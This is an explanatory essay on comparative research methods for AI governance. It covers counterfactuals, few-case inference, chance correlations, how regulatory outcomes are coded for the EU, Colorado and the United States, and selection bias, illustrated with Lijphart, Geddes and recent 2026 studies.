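# Drawing valid conclusions about AI governance from a few jurisdictions

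## The comparative method and the problem of few cases

Comparative research on AI governance examines how jurisdictions regulate artificial intelligence, why their rules differ, and what effects the rules have. A jurisdiction is any authority that makes binding rules for a territory, such as the European Union, Japan or California. The methods come mostly from political science, where researchers comparing revolutions or constitutions have long faced the same problem. They have few cases, the cases differ in dozens of ways, and nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The record on AI regulation is also very short. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and adopted it in 2024, and few other jurisdictions have a comparable law.

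People still draw broad conclusions from this record. Three common ones are that strict rules slow innovation, that EU rules spread worldwide, and that governments regulate after a crisis.

Companies, think tanks and politicians regularly claim that regulation stifles innovation, according to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*. The evidence usually cited is research on the EU's data protection law (the GDPR, in force since 2018), broad comparisons between Europe and the United States, and small firms' compliance costs. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) looked for systematic evidence and found surprisingly little. Most of what they found was individual cases and anecdotes. Research that properly supported the claim would have to show how much innovation the same places would have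 had under looser rules, and include places outside Europe.

The "Brussels effect" is the claim that EU rules spread beyond the EU. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that supporters of the AI Act have presented it as a future global standard. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two ways the effect could happen: companies could change the products they sell outside the EU, or foreign governments could write similar laws. This distinction helps explain how recent findings can point in opposite directions. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) covered an analysis of 2,973 companies in which 47% of the firms citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. That figure is the foreign share of firms citing the Act, not the share of foreign firms that cite it, and a firm can cite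 a law without changing anything. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* looked at governments and found few imitators. Showing a Brussels effect requires evidence that a company or legislature did something because of the EU's rules that it would not have done for its own reasons.

A list of scandals that led to laws cannot test the crisis claim, because it leaves out the crises that led to no law and the laws that no crisis preceded. This is a form of selection bias, an error that arises when the way someone picks cases is related to the outcome. The AI Act may be a law that no crisis preceded. According to a study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, the EU tried to get ahead of AI harms before anyone fully understood them, while US states have mostly reacted.

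### Cases, populations and counterfactuals

This section illustrates its terms with one example claim, "a horizontal AI law slows the growth of AI patenting". A horizontal AI law is a statute that sets binding duties for AI across sectors. Patents are a crude measure of innovation, but they can be counted.

A *case* is one instance of the thing under study, here one jurisdiction over a stated period, such as the EU from 2016 to 2021. The *population* is every case the claim covers, studied or not. For this claim, it is every jurisdiction that has passed or might pass a horizontal AI law, and most of those laws do not exist yet. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same case without the supposed cause. Here, it is AI patenting in the EU over the same years with no AI Act.

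King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, build their definition of a cause on the counterfactual. The causal effect of the law in the EU is a difference:

effect = (patent growth with the law) − (patent growth in the same place and years without it)

A law's effect is the difference between the outcome with the law and the outcome without it, and only one of these can be observed. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and no amount of data or diligence removes it. King and colleagues add that the counterfactual must be defined carefully. "Without the AI Act" could mean no rules at all, voluntary guidelines, or separate laws in the member states, and each alternative gives a different effect. They also warn against holding constant anything that follows from the cause. For example, comparing only firms with equal compliance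 spending leaves out one of the main ways an AI law might slow patenting.

Since the missing term is unobservable, researchers borrow a stand-in from somewhere else, and the choice of stand-in can decide the answer. Tomić and Dragičević compared AI patent applications at the European Patent Office in 2021, the year of the proposal, with the 2016–20 average. EU applications grew by 97.9%, American ones by 78.6%, and those of the rest of the world by 102.3%. With the United States as the stand-in, the EU did about 19 percentage points better than it would have done without the proposal. With the rest of the world as the stand-in, it did about 4 points worse. The data are the same in both calculations. What differs is the assumption that the stand-in would have behaved as the EU would have, which King and colleagues call unit homogeneity and which nobody can fully test. (One year of data after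 a proposal is thin evidence in any case, and Tomić and Dragičević decline to make strong claims from it.)

### Lijphart's diagnosis

The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the standard account of how to compare when few cases are available. In *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (1971), he treats comparison as one of four basic ways to establish general empirical propositions, alongside experiments, statistics and case studies. On his account, a scientific explanation must show that two or more variables (features that differ between cases) are related and hold all other variables constant, and these two parts are inseparable.

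Experiments are the best way to isolate the effect of a cause. The researcher sorts subjects into two groups at random, exposes one group to the cause, and can attribute any difference to it. Statistical research approximates this by dividing up the sample. In Lijphart's example, a researcher studying the link between education and political participation sorts people by age, because younger people have had more schooling, and looks for the link within each age group. The comparative method follows the same logic with more than one case but too few to divide up in this way. Lijphart sees no sharp line between the statistical and comparative methods, which he says differ only in the number of cases.

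A comparison of a few jurisdictions runs out of cases after only two or three controls. Suppose five jurisdictions have usable records on AI law and AI patenting. Rich jurisdictions patent more, so the researcher separates rich from poor and has perhaps three cases in one group and two in the other. Separating those with large AI subsidies from those without makes four groups, with about one case in each. A third yes/no control makes eight groups, at least three of them empty, and leaves nothing to compare. Lijphart calls this problem "many variables, small number of cases". All social science has to deal with many variables, but this is much harder with few cases.

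He proposed four remedies: find more cases, merge variables that measure much the same thing, compare cases that are alike in most respects, and concentrate on the few variables that are theoretically important. Some of these conflict. For example, adding Brazil, Kenya and Texas to a study of the EU increases the number of cases but makes them less alike.

Lijphart also warned against giving too much weight to a single contrary case. One law passed without a crisis, for example, only slightly weakens the claim that crises make regulation more likely. He admitted making this mistake himself when he used the stable six-party system of the interwar Netherlands against a proposition linking many parties to instability. Contrary cases refute a claim about likelihood only when there are enough of them to make the relationship disappear. This advice is sound but hard to follow with five cases, because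 one contrary case is a fifth of the evidence.

Opinion has changed on how much the method can achieve by itself. In 1971 Lijphart recommended statistics wherever possible and saw the comparison of a few cases as a first stage, in which researchers form hypotheses to test later on larger samples. In *The Comparative Method* (1993), Collier found this rationale too modest, because the difficulty is only partly a shortage of time and money. Much of it is that concepts stop fitting as researchers apply them to more places. In a letter in the APSA-CP Newsletter (1998), Collier pointed out that Lijphart himself had come to stress that small studies help avoid this problem, and that researchers often return to a few cases after the statistical work to check what the numbers measure. This seems right for AI law. Someone who has read five statutes closely will notice that "high-risk system" means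 different things in them, which a dataset of fifty may hide.

### What kind of claim is it?

An *outcome claim* is about whether, how often or how strongly a cause produces a result. An example is "Horizontal AI laws slow AI patenting." A *mechanism claim* is about the steps by which a cause produced a result in a particular case. An example is that a law's documentation requirement led a company to move engineers from research to paperwork, which reduced its patent filings.

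Evidence for one of these can leave the other wide open. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* covered a survey in which a third of European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements. That is decent evidence of a mechanism. It does not settle the total effect on innovation, because other mechanisms may push the other way. In the GDPR research that Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen review, compliance costs diverted money from product development, and the same law raised demand for privacy-enhancing technology. On the outcome side, the Social Science Research Council summarises a six-year study of AI in healthcare that found no significant change in device approvals, patent filings or venture funding after the announcement of the AI Act, apart from a difference between EU and non-EU averages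 in one dataset. So it is quite possible that the developers are right about their features and that the total barely moved. (A null result in one sector over a few years is weak evidence too.)

King and colleagues argue that outcomes come before mechanisms, because a researcher can define a law's effect without knowing how the law works. In their view, each link in a proposed mechanism is itself a causal claim with its own missing counterfactual. For example, a researcher cannot observe whether the company would have filed more patents if it had kept its engineers in research. King and colleagues still regard mechanisms as useful, since each link gives the researcher something else to observe.

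Explaining one known event also differs from estimating the general effect of a cause. *A Tale of Two Cultures* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2006) discusses these as the "causes-of-effects" and "effects-of-causes" approaches. Asking why AI patenting slowed in one country after 2021 means working backwards from a result, while asking how much a horizontal AI law changes AI patenting on average means working forwards from a cause across a population. The paper's example of a respectable backward question is why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, which nobody considered unscientific when the physicist Richard Feynman testified about it. But a correct answer to a backward question may be of little use in answering the forward one. For example, if patenting slowed because a new law arrived in the same year that the country's largest AI laboratory went bankrupt, that explanation is true but may never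 apply anywhere else.

Backward explanations often use the language of necessary and sufficient conditions. A *necessary condition* is one without which the outcome does not occur. A *sufficient condition* is a condition, or a combination of conditions, that always brings about the outcome. In an invented example with five jurisdictions, AI patenting slowed in A, B and C but not in D and E. If only A, B and C have a horizontal AI law, the law is both necessary and sufficient for a slowdown within these five. If D has the law too, the law is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because patenting did not slow in D. If instead only A and B have the law, it may be sufficient but cannot be necessary, because the slowdown in C must have had a different cause. The possibility of reaching the same outcome from different causes is called equifinality.

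### One logic or two cultures?

Scholars have long disputed whether the two kinds of question call for two kinds of method. King and colleagues argue that they do not. In their view, qualitative research (few cases, much detail, no statistics) and quantitative research differ in style, but the best work of both kinds follows one logic of inference. They cite Lisa Martin's study of economic sanctions, in which she analysed 99 cases statistically and then examined six in detail where the numbers were ambiguous. They therefore advise people with few cases to collect more observations, use fewer explanations, and report how uncertain the conclusion is.

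Mahoney and Goertz answer that qualitative researchers are often doing something different from statistical researchers, and doing it properly. Statistical researchers estimate average effects and can treat a case that doesn't fit as noise, while qualitative researchers try to explain every case in their scope, so a single misfit can require a new theory. The claim that a crisis is necessary for AI regulation is about sets. It means that every jurisdiction that regulates AI belongs to the set of those that had a crisis. Evidence that crises raise the probability of regulation on average does not establish this stronger claim. King and colleagues had already argued that the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions largely disappears once causes are probabilistic. Mahoney and Goertz respond that methods now exist for testing necessary and sufficient conditions that hold only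 with some probability.

For AI governance, the most important part of the dispute is whether a finding from one set of cases holds in another. If a condition is necessary in a whole population, it follows logically that it is necessary in every group within it. An average effect, however, may not hold in every group. For example, AI laws could slow patenting on average across fifty jurisdictions but speed it up in the ten richest. Mahoney and Goertz grant that qualitative findings are more fragile than quantitative ones when extended from a few cases to many, because each added case may bring causes that the original cases lacked. Qualitative researchers limit their claims to a narrow range of cases for this reason.

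Quantitative and qualitative researchers agree more than their dispute suggests about claims like "strict rules slow innovation", when the evidence comes from a few jurisdictions and the claim is about all of them. Both object, quantitative researchers because the design has too few observations and qualitative researchers because the claim goes beyond its scope. They still disagree about whether it is enough to explain why the EU passed its AI Act. Mahoney and Goertz would say it is, but a forecaster needs more than an explanation of one case.

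### How easily chance produces a perfect fit

King and colleagues state the limit as a rule: each observation can support one inference at most. They illustrate it with a study that has three cases and seven plausible explanations, and no amount of further detail about the three cases as wholes will show which explanations are right. Their small algebraic example carries over to AI law. Suppose patent growth in one jurisdiction fell by 35 points, and the jurisdiction scores 3 on the strictness of its AI law and 5 on the severity of a funding drought. The effects per point, b₁ for the law and b₂ for the drought, must satisfy

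35 = 3b₁ + 5b₂

The values b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 1 solve this equation and make strictness the stronger influence per point. The values b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 4 also solve it, as do b₁ = −10 and b₂ = 13, which would mean that the strict law *increased* patenting and only the drought reduced it. The single case is equally consistent with all three explanations.

With several cases the problem takes a different form: some explanation will fit perfectly by luck. Go back to jurisdictions A to E, with a slowdown in the first three only. Pick a yes/no condition that has nothing to do with patenting and is equally likely to be present or absent in each place, like the toss of a coin. It matches all five outcomes with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. That sounds reassuringly small. But researchers rarely consider only one condition. They look at whether the country has a federal system, a data protection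 authority, a large technology sector, a recent scandal, an election that year, and so on. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

or 27%, even though none of the ten has any effect. If the researcher would also accept a mirror image (the slowdown occurs exactly where the condition is *absent*), each candidate has two ways to fit, and the figure rises to 48%.

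| Number of cases | 1 candidate condition | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% | 93% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 27% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 4% | 8% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

These figures are for a perfect match, which would make the condition both necessary and sufficient. Weaker claims are much more likely to fit the cases by chance. A condition looks necessary if it is present in A, B and C. If a coin toss decides whether it is present in each case, this happens one time in eight, and the chance that at least one of ten candidates looks necessary is 74%. A condition is consistent with being sufficient if it is absent in D and E, and the chance that at least one of ten meets this test is 94%.

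The 27% is the chance that a list of ten useless conditions yields a perfect fit. The probability that a condition found this way is useless is a different figure, because it also depends on how plausible the condition was beforehand. The 27% is also calculated as if the conditions were independent. Real conditions are often correlated (rich countries tend to have both data protection authorities and large technology sectors), so ten candidates may amount to four or five separate ones, which makes a lucky fit less likely. But when one of a group of correlated conditions fits, the others usually fit as well, and the cases can't be used to distinguish them. For example, the EU paired the AI Act with a Chips Act worth €43 billion, and Tomić and Dragičević accordingly read their AI result as the effect of rules and industrial policy together. If some of the five jurisdictions copied their laws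 from one another, there are also fewer than five separate outcomes to match, which makes a lucky fit more likely.

Naming a single condition before looking at the outcomes reduces the risk from 27% to 3% and requires no extra data, but it does not remove every limit of having few cases. Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other economies chosen to track the EU's patenting before each regulation, and measured how far the real EU's patenting departed from it afterwards. To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the exercise for each of the eleven comparison economies and ranked the EU among the twelve results. For the AI Act, the EU came seventh, which gives a p-value of 0.58. Even if it had come first, the p-value would have been 1/12, or about 0.08, so no result from twelve economies could have met the usual 0.05 threshold.

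## What counts as an AI governance outcome

In the invented examples above, the outcome was simply whether AI patenting slowed in a jurisdiction. Whether a jurisdiction "regulates AI" is harder to record because the phrase can refer to at least six levels of outcome. The government may have published a strategy, adopted a law, brought the law's duties into force, enforced them, changed what companies do, or reduced harm. A jurisdiction can reach one level without reaching the next.

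| Level | What a researcher would record | What can still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy published | An official document setting out aims for AI | No company has a new duty |
| Law adopted | A statute and the date it passed | Its duties start years later, or never |
| Duties in force | Obligations that bind companies now | Nobody checks whether companies comply |
| Rules enforced | Investigations, orders or fines | Companies pay the fine and carry on |
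| Company behaviour changed | A product, test or practice that differs because of the rule | The harm comes from somewhere else |
| Harm reduced | Fewer or milder injuries than there would have been without the rule | The rule costs more than it saves |

A finding at one level doesn't establish the outcome at the next, because each step depends on different people and conditions. Adopting a law takes a majority in a legislature. Enforcing it takes staff, technical skill and access to company records. Companies then decide whether to comply, weighing the cost against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Their compliance reduces harm only if the conduct they changed was causing it. For example, every large company could label its AI-generated video as a law requires, and fraud could still continue through unlabelled video made with software that anyone can download.

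Anyone can look up whether a law passed, but showing that it changed company behaviour or reduced harm requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### The EU, Colorado and the United States in late 2026

The EU's AI Act is at different levels for different kinds of AI. It entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply in phases, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks, like the models behind chatbots) applied from August 2025. Duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them five weeks before that date. They are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone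 systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products such as medical devices, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement.

The EU has adopted a law on high-risk AI, but most of that law's duties are a year or more away. Until December 2027, a study that dates the AI Act to 2024 and looks for effects on companies that make hiring software can only detect companies preparing for the duties or betting on another postponement. Recording the whole Act as delayed would also be wrong. The National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from December 2026.

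The EU has got further with general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler treats as active enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

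Whether a request for information counts as enforcement is a coding decision. A researcher who counts any formal use of the powers would code the EU as "rules enforced" from August, while one who requires an order or a fine would probably have had nothing to record by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission putting further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also covers an open letter urging the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states, to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The letter complains that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. If that is right, changes in company behaviour will be hard to observe even with enforcement under way.

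In 2024, Colorado adopted the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, which required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The state then repealed it and passed a more limited law. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that the replacement covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of high-risk systems and avoids mentioning discrimination. Chee links the change to industry complaints and to a federal executive order that threatened to withhold some funding over "onerous" state AI laws. A dataset has to include both laws to show this retreat. If it recorded only the first, it would count Colorado as a success for comprehensive regulation.

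The federal government is close to the opposite case. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On "horizontal AI law adopted" the United States is a no, yet it had forced models off the market before the EU's powers to restrict access to such models had even begun. (None of this shows whether the withdrawal reduced any harm.)

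Export controls are law, so this is ordinary enforcement of an existing statute. Whether a study includes the withdrawal therefore depends on which laws it counts. A study of AI statutes would miss it. If the study instead counted every law that officials could use against an AI company, it would have to include consumer protection and product liability, and nearly every country would then count as regulating AI.

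The American case also shows that a jurisdiction can reach one level without reaching the ones before it, so findings about successive levels can't always be combined. Suppose that five of twenty jurisdictions have a horizontal AI law, and three of those five enforce rules against AI companies. Four others enforce rules using older powers such as export controls, and companies change their behaviour only in those four. Most jurisdictions with an AI law then enforce rules (3 of 5), and companies change their behaviour in most jurisdictions that enforce rules (4 of 7). But companies change their behaviour in none of the five jurisdictions with an AI law. Combining the two findings would require showing that enforcement changes behaviour specifically in jurisdictions with an AI law.

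### How three 2026 studies coded countries

Three recent, careful comparisons of national AI policy all analyze documents by coding them. They differ in which documents they use and how finely they read them.

The broadest comparison is of national strategies. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers looked at the 56 countries with a flagship national AI strategy on x.Machina, a policy database they co-founded. They scored each country's most recent strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring doesn't rely only on shared keywords, so two strategies can be close while using different vocabulary. Grouping countries with similar profiles produced four clusters. One leans towards ethics and regulation, another towards growth (with climate and data), and a third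 towards economic and public-sector themes. The fourth is a small group whose strategies cover all eight themes only lightly.

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. Their "middle powers", such as Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the EU, host no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers. The researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" only after completing a search, so that jurisdictions without a rule would not be confused with those nobody had checked.

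Schwab and colleagues' results depend heavily on how strictly one defines an outcome. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only the EU has binding horizontal law in all four areas. The claim that countries are regulating AI evaluation could rest on 136 provisions or on two. Of the 136 provisions on model evaluation, only six are in binding law, a much smaller share than for provisions overall. Four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and two of those four apply to the company that built the model.

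Binding force is also an unreliable guide to company behaviour. On paper, Japan and Canada both rely on non-binding instruments. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", while a Canadian expert said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because major developers of advanced models haven't signed it. One interview per country is thin evidence, but it suggests that researchers can't assume non-binding instruments have no effect. Schwab and colleagues say they coded what instruments require, "not what happens in practice".

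Coding errors can occur even at the level of text. In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues report that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in the body they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI statute as one. Their summary table credits Taiwan with evaluation provisions, but the text lists it among the places with none. In a sample of twenty, reclassifying one jurisdiction changes a percentage by five points. Schwab and colleagues also based their definitions partly on the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's top position. They chose the twenty jurisdictions for range and advise against generalising from them.

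Prabhakar and colleagues developed a scoring method using China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The method assesses all of a jurisdiction's official instruments together, as they stood on a stated date, so that nobody can pick the one law that makes the jurisdiction look good. An evaluator scores each item in the framework from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive) and cites the provision behind the score. If the evaluator searches but can't determine whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. For example, a jurisdiction with two items at 4 and a third marked "not scorable" averages 4, but it would average 3 if the evaluator scored the third item as absent.

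So far the framework is mostly a method. Prabhakar and colleagues publish no full country scores, only an example on legal force, in which the AI Act and South Korea's statute each get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework gets 2. That three-point gap nearly vanishes in the overall score. The five categories have equal weight, the category containing legal force has six criteria, and the relevant criterion has at least four items. The gap therefore moves the total by at most

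3 × 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.025

on a scale from 1 to 5. Other items, such as those on sanctions, would probably widen it. Still, two countries could have nearly equal totals when one has binding duties and the other has advice, and Prabhakar and colleagues rightly tell readers to start with the category results. They also state that their eight jurisdictions are not a representative sample and "cannot establish global prevalence". A finding that two of the eight put a comprehensive AI statute at the centre of their policy, for example, is no basis for saying that a quarter of the world's governments do.

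### The American, European and Chinese models

A study of three jurisdictions can't show whether the types of AI governance it finds fit anywhere else. A familiar account divides the world into three models, led by innovation in the United States, by regulation in the EU and by the state in China. Euronews' headline *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) is a press version of this account, and Lin, Hua and Ying (2026) defend a scholarly version in *The AI triad*. They combined policy documents with technical and industrial data and found three "fundamentally divergent" paradigms, which they expect to keep moving apart. But they studied only China, the United States and the EU, and any three places that differ enough will yield three types.

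Antoine and Chalmers had enough countries to test the three-model account, at least for strategies, and it fit poorly. The American strategy is in the growth cluster with those of Australia and Britain, as the account would predict, but also with those of Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. China's is in a cluster with India's and Japan's. EU members are in all four clusters. France and Germany are in the ethics and regulation cluster; Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Sweden are in the growth cluster with the United States; Estonia, Greece and Lithuania are in China's cluster; and Cyprus and Finland are in the low-engagement cluster.

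Strategy texts aren't law. Those thirteen EU countries are spread across four clusters, but the same AI Act binds all of them. For working out what duties a company faces in Estonia, knowing whether Estonia is in the EU is far more useful than knowing its cluster. Antoine and Chalmers argue that the three-model story will mislead anyone who uses it to anticipate regulatory direction. Their evidence doesn't show this, because they didn't test whether strategy texts predict regulation any better.

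Measuring governance by strategies also makes the result depend on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States, and they note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. Strategies can also be a poor guide to a country's resources. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compared 117 policy and regulatory documents with countries' actual positions in the AI supply chain and found that the two did not match in some countries. Policies tended to name visible end products such as language models and to omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them.

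One of Antoine and Chalmers's criticisms still holds after the reply, because it concerns the labels themselves. "Innovation-led" describes what a government wants from AI, "regulation-led" describes how it governs AI, and "state-led" mixes the two. A country can want growth and regulate strictly, so more than one label can apply to it.

Countries also don't fall neatly into three groups by their laws. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, as the EU does, but pairs it with industrial support. Japan has an AI statute with no fines for private companies. The United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators. China has many binding rules but no single AI law. "Pledges" is also a poor description of American policy after June 2026. The three models seem to be a fair first description of three places, but they don't describe other countries well.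 That judgement covers only texts and laws. None of these studies has tested whether the division holds for enforcement or company behaviour.

### Why most indices count documents

Documents are usually public and dated, and a small team can read them quickly. Schwab and colleagues covered twenty jurisdictions in under eight weeks with five researchers. Measuring effects requires duties that have applied long enough to have an effect, data that companies often keep private, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. For the EU's high-risk rules, that work can't properly begin before December 2027. Enforcement records are also unevenly available, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that in China they are more public in some sectors than in others. Some documents are unavailable too. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security because governments often don't publish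 the relevant instruments.

One problem with counting documents is deciding what counts as one. In June 2026 the Council of the EU adopted the amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* logs this adoption under design requirements for those systems, and a separate Digital Policy Alert entry logs it under testing requirements. Separate entries make sense in a database that people search by topic, but anyone who counted them to measure regulatory activity would record this one postponement as two new steps towards regulating high-risk AI.

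Some indices cover more than policy documents. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which Prabhakar and colleagues review, covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes evidence about implementation and the role of civil society. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments, but it measures whether a government is equipped to use AI, so a country could rank highly with no AI law. Evidence that a policy was implemented is closer to evidence of its effect than the text of a statute is, but it still doesn't show what would have happened without the policy.

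Whether a document count is an adequate measure depends on the claim. Adopted laws are the right thing to count when testing whether other governments copy EU law, although the count alone can't show copying. If the claim is that strict rules slow innovation, a document index measures only the supposed cause, and measures it badly if it gives a law the same score before and after its duties apply. Forecasts also depend on which outcome is counted. "Brazil will regulate AI by 2028" could be true if adopting a law is enough, but false if the law's duties must apply by then.

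## How the choice of jurisdictions biases the answer

Most researchers who study an outcome look at the places where it happened. To learn why governments pass AI laws, for example, they read about governments that passed them. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome (or on the "dependent variable"), and it can give a wrong answer even when the facts of every case are right.

In an invented set of 20 jurisdictions, 16 had a public AI incident, such as a scandal over a biased benefits system, and 4 had none.

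| | Passed an AI law | Passed no AI law | Share that passed a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (16) | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| No incident (4) | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Suppose 16 of 20 jurisdictions had an AI incident. Half of those 16 then passed an AI law, and so did half of the other four, so incidents made no difference. A researcher who studies only the ten jurisdictions with a law would find that an incident preceded eight of the laws, and might take this as strong support for the claim that governments regulate after a crisis. But the 80% rate reflects only how common incidents are, since eight of the ten jurisdictions without a law also had one.

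### What a cut-off does to a relationship

In the incident example, selection made a useless condition look like a cause. Selection can also make a real cause look weak when the outcome is a matter of degree. Suppose nine jurisdictions are each scored on public concern about AI and on how strict their AI rules are. Three score 1 for concern, three score 2 and three score 3.

| Public concern | Strictness of the three jurisdictions | Average strictness | Average among those scoring 4 or more |
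|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 |

Across all nine jurisdictions, each extra point of concern goes with two extra points of strictness. A researcher who studies only the six with fairly strict rules (4 or more) finds that it goes with one extra point, half the true figure. The sample includes one low-concern jurisdiction, where something other than concern, perhaps an energetic minister, raised strictness to 4. It excludes the two low-concern jurisdictions where nothing did so.

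Restricting the range of the supposed cause doesn't bias the estimated effect in this way, as long as the relationship is a straight line. If the researcher keeps every jurisdiction with a concern score of 2 or 3, the average outcomes are 4 and 6, so the estimated effect is still two points.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, give a larger example, in which keeping only the cases with high outcomes reduces the slope from 0.77 to 0.18. They also explain why studying the remaining cases closely doesn't help. A researcher who interviews officials in the strict jurisdictions will probably discover the energetic minister. This is a real finding about that place, but it doesn't show that ministers matter more than public concern everywhere. Even a researcher who only cares about the strict jurisdictions will get a better estimate of the effect of public concern there by using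 the full set of jurisdictions, provided that concern has the same effect in all of them.

### Geddes's three tests

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) took three well-known arguments based on selected cases and tested them on wider sets of cases.

People who argued that repressing labour helps poor countries grow had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept unions weak. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or fully controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Among countries at least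 as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

A specialist might study East Asian countries because they are familiar, and still select for high growth without meaning to. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa and 2.2% in Latin America.

The second argument came from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. She argued that foreign military pressure forces a state into reforms, the reforms split the elite, and peasants in self-governing villages take the chance to revolt. She gave contrasting cases for some of these steps but not for the role of foreign pressure. Geddes therefore looked at nine Latin American countries that had the kinds of elites and villages the argument required. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and also suffered an invasion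 or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Seven defeats led to no revolution, and the revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 happened without a prior defeat. Only Bolivia fit the argument, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952.

The third argument depended on when the data stopped. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that Chile's competing groups and politicians would eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that those two years were unusual. Studies of AI law are prone to the same error because they tend to end with the latest news. A history of American AI regulation that stopped in 2024 would have included Colorado's adoption of a comprehensive law but missed its repeal.

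### Disputes over the tests

Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), pointed out that Geddes's own Latin American data fit a weaker version of Skocpol's claim. Defeat in war was neither necessary nor sufficient for revolution in those countries, but a threat might still make revolution more likely. Testing that means comparing the rate of revolution after a defeat with the rate without one. One of the eight defeats led to a revolution. To estimate the rate without a defeat, Sekhon divided the years with neither defeat nor revolution into 20-year blocks and added the two revolutions that followed no defeat. That rate was about one in 18 or one in 34, depending on which countries he included.

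So revolutions were at least twice as common after a defeat. This is weak evidence, because without Bolivia's revolution the rate after a defeat would be zero. Sekhon adds that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, in which case the threat itself may have no effect. He still accepts Geddes's criticism of the design, since Skocpol hadn't provided the data needed to compare the two rates.

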